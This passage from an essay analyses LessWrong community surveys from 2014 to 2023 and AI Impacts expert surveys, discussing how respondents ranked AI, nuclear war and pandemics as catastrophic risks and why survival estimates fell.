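AI's share was 17.6% in both 2014 and 2016 when calculated on the same basis. JD's write-up reports a rise of one percentage point because it compares a share of everyone who took the 2014 survey with a share of those who answered the question in 2016. AI dropped to third place only because nuclear war gained four points.

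Nuclear war led AI by 55 votes, a score of 2.3 on the test used for the earlier tallies. This was the first time the gap between AI and one of its two nearest rivals was larger than chance would easily explain. Nuclear war was only 29 votes behind the bioengineered pandemic, a score of 1.1, so first place was less secure than in the three previous surveys. JD wondered whether new respondents or the geopolitical situation had caused nuclear war's rise.

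The respondents were a different mixture. A table of how many members of each community called themselves effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and time) covered 354 people from LessWrong and 837 from Alexander's blog. If the blog's readers had been much less worried about AI than LessWrong regulars, AI's share should have fallen, unless the regulars had become more worried in the meantime. The simpler explanation is that the two groups had similar views on AI.

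Respondents' donations, reported in the same write-up, did not follow the vote. Respondents said they had given $141,792 to MIRI in the past year and $491 to charities working against nuclear catastrophe, although 55 more people had named nuclear war than AI as the most likely disaster. Dividing the totals by the average gifts gives 100 donors to MIRI and six to the nuclear charities. Some of the difference must come from MIRI's long ties to the site.

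The 2016 mean for survival, 76.3%, is the highest of any LessWrong survey with a published figure, and probably the least affected by entry errors. To catch people who typed decimals instead of percentages, JD asked for the probability that a fair coin comes up heads. The average answer was 49.8%, with a standard deviation of 3 points. If about six of the 1,604 respondents typed .5, that would produce both numbers. Decimals may have lowered the 2011 mean, but they can hardly have affected this one.

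Another 2016 question came closer to the subject of machines killing people. Respondents had to choose, from four options, their two biggest worries if machines ended almost all employment. The option in which the machines have no need of us and we starve or are "otherwise liquidated" received 416 of the 2,538 ticks. Since each person ticked two options, about 1,269 people answered, and one in three chose that fate. Far more, 84%, worried that the rich would keep everything for themselves. JD admitted that the question was flawed because it required exactly two worries, so some people must have ticked a box they did not much care about.

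### Four more surveys and no ranking

The 2017 survey got about 300 completed responses, the fewest since 2009. In the post *HOWTO* (2017), JD took most of the blame for the low turnout. The survey no longer had "diaspora" in its name, and people who had read the Sequences but now spent their time elsewhere told JD they had thought it was meant for other people. Alexander did not link to it. The form was one very long page, and at one point the software displayed a false warning to most visitors that their answers could not be saved.

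A reader who listed every survey's turnout in the comments hoped JD would still write up the results, since "300 beats zero". No tally seems to have followed. Another reader had once planned to take over from Alexander but had lost interest because the respondents might no longer overlap much with those of 2009.

The next attempt had 32 questions. According to its announcement, *2020 LessWrong Demographics Survey* (2020), it was not a return of the old annual survey. *2020 LessWrong Demographics Survey Results* (Jacobs, 2020) reported 61 respondents, so few that a ranking of eight disasters would have meant little. If they had voted in the same proportions as the 2016 respondents, 14 would have chosen a bioengineered pandemic and 11 unfriendly AI.

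A member called Screwtape revived the census in early 2023 and counted it as the 2022 survey. According to *2022 Survey Results*, Screwtape chose not to advertise it elsewhere, in order to reach people who still read LessWrong. The survey therefore had a more clearly defined target group than the 2016 one, but it drew only 186 respondents, 172 of them in the first week. Screwtape thought turnout was low mainly because the annual tradition had lapsed. Many more people felt some attachment to LessWrong. In Alexander's 2022 survey on his own blog, 936 people called themselves members of the LessWrong community, and another 2,846 said "sorta".

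For the 2023 survey, Screwtape asked people in related communities to spread the link and got 558 responses. Three-quarters of those who said where they had found the survey named LessWrong, and a sixth named the chat service Discord. The questions from the 2024 census became the starting point for the 2025 one.

Respondents to the 2023 survey gave eighteen probabilities, but the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI was still not among them. The eighteen included the chance that OpenAI would release GPT-5 before the end of 2024 and, as a check for joke answers, the chance that Barack Obama was secretly a hippopotamus. While planning the form, Screwtape had listed the survival question among those only "tangentially" about AI.

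### Why the survival answers fell

Between 2016 and 2022 the mean answer to the survival question fell by 17 points. The 2022 sample was small, but the standard error of the difference is only about 2.6 points, and the 2023 survey gave almost the same result with three times as many people. Answers also varied more. The standard deviation rose from 23 points to more than 30, and a quarter of the 2023 respondents gave humanity a 30% chance of surviving or less.

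Estimates of survival should have risen over time, as Screwtape noticed, because every safe year leaves fewer years for a disaster before 2100. Someone who in 2009 expected a 20% risk of disaster by 2100, at a constant yearly rate, should have raised their estimate of survival to about 83% by 2023, but the median respondent said 65%.

Part of the fall could come from the question's misleading heading, which Screwtape had kept. But if respondents' views had not changed since 2016, about a third of them would have had to enter the chance of a catastrophe by mistake to bring the mean down to 59%. Some surely did, but a third is hard to believe of people who had been arguing about probabilities for years.

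A change in who answered is a more serious possibility. The share of respondents who worked in AI or studied it was 3% in 2014, 18% in 2022 and 16% in 2023. In 2023, 525 people said how long they had been in the community. Of these, 290 had found it within the previous five years, and only 92 had been there for more than ten. So most of the 2023 respondents could not have taken the 2009–2014 surveys, and "the same readers" describes them only loosely.

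Small surveys also tend to attract the most devoted readers. In 2022, 56% of respondents had read at least three-quarters of the Sequences, compared with 45% in 2014. Judging by the link in 2014 between pessimism and agreement with MIRI's mission, the mean would have been less than 5 points lower that year if every respondent had agreed as strongly as possible. But it fell by more than 14 points between 2014 and 2023. Devotion to the cause, as people felt it in 2014, therefore explains at most a third of the fall.

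The rest must come from beliefs that were rare in 2014, whether old readers changed their minds or new ones arrived with different views. The Singularity dates support this. In 2014 a quarter of those who gave a date chose 2150 or later. In 2023 three-quarters chose 2060 or earlier, which is twenty years before the median answer in the 2016 survey, and a quarter chose 2033 or earlier.

No published analysis separates the two explanations by comparing the survival answers of old and new members. The data might allow one, since both surveys asked how long people had been in the community. Screwtape did compare answers with regular meetup attendance in 2022, and the correlation with survival was 0.001. That is some evidence that the most involved members were no longer the gloomiest, as they had been in 2011. With only 160 people, though, the analysis could easily have missed a correlation as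 large as 0.15 in either direction.

If Screwtape had kept the first-choice question, unfriendly AI would probably have come first in 2022 or 2023. Respondents expected powerful AI much sooner, more of them worked on it, and they saw more danger overall. But this evidence is indirect, and Covid-19 and the war in Ukraine had given people new reasons to name a pandemic or nuclear war.

### AI researchers and the direct question

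AI researchers, however, were asked the question directly. The research group AI Impacts surveyed them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the *FAQ* on its Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Respondents gave the probability that the long-run effect of advanced AI on humanity would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The median was 5% in both 2016 and 2022.

*Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) charts the results of the 2023 round, which also produced a median of about 5%. The LessWrong surveys lack a figure of this kind. Like Müller and Bostrom's figure, though, this one has no deadline and assumes that advanced AI is developed.

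Respondents were also more divided than the median suggests. In *2022 AI expert survey results*, 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and another 25% gave 0%. About a quarter were in between, where the median lies. The figures also depended on the wording. Two new questions in 2022 asked explicitly about human extinction, and the median was 10% for extinction caused by human failure to control AI but 5% for extinction caused by AI in general. The write-up called this weird and suggested that it might have happened because different people got the two questions.

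When Grace's post appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader objected to the 15% response rate. The reader argued that many AI researchers are not very concerned about the risks, so they may never have opened the survey, and their answers would have been different. The reader acknowledged that the survey team had taken steps against this. AI Impacts replied to criticism of this kind in its *FAQ*, arguing that misunderstandings, perhaps partly due to the terse 2022 write-up, had led people to underrate the method.

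The objection is sound. Suppose a quarter of those who answered in 2023 said 0%, as in 2022. For the median of everyone invited to be 0%, 54% of those who did not reply would have to hold that view, more than twice the rate among those who did. A median of 1% or 2% would need a smaller difference and is easy to imagine. LessWrong's surveys have no known response rate because nobody knows how many people saw the link.

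By 2023 the typical LessWrong respondent gave a 35% chance that some disaster would kill more than 90% of humanity before 2100. If AI accounted for only a third of that, the chance of an AI disaster on this scale would be nearly 12%, more than twice the researchers' median. In 2009–2014 the typical respondent gave 20% for all disasters together, and a third of that would have been less than 7%.
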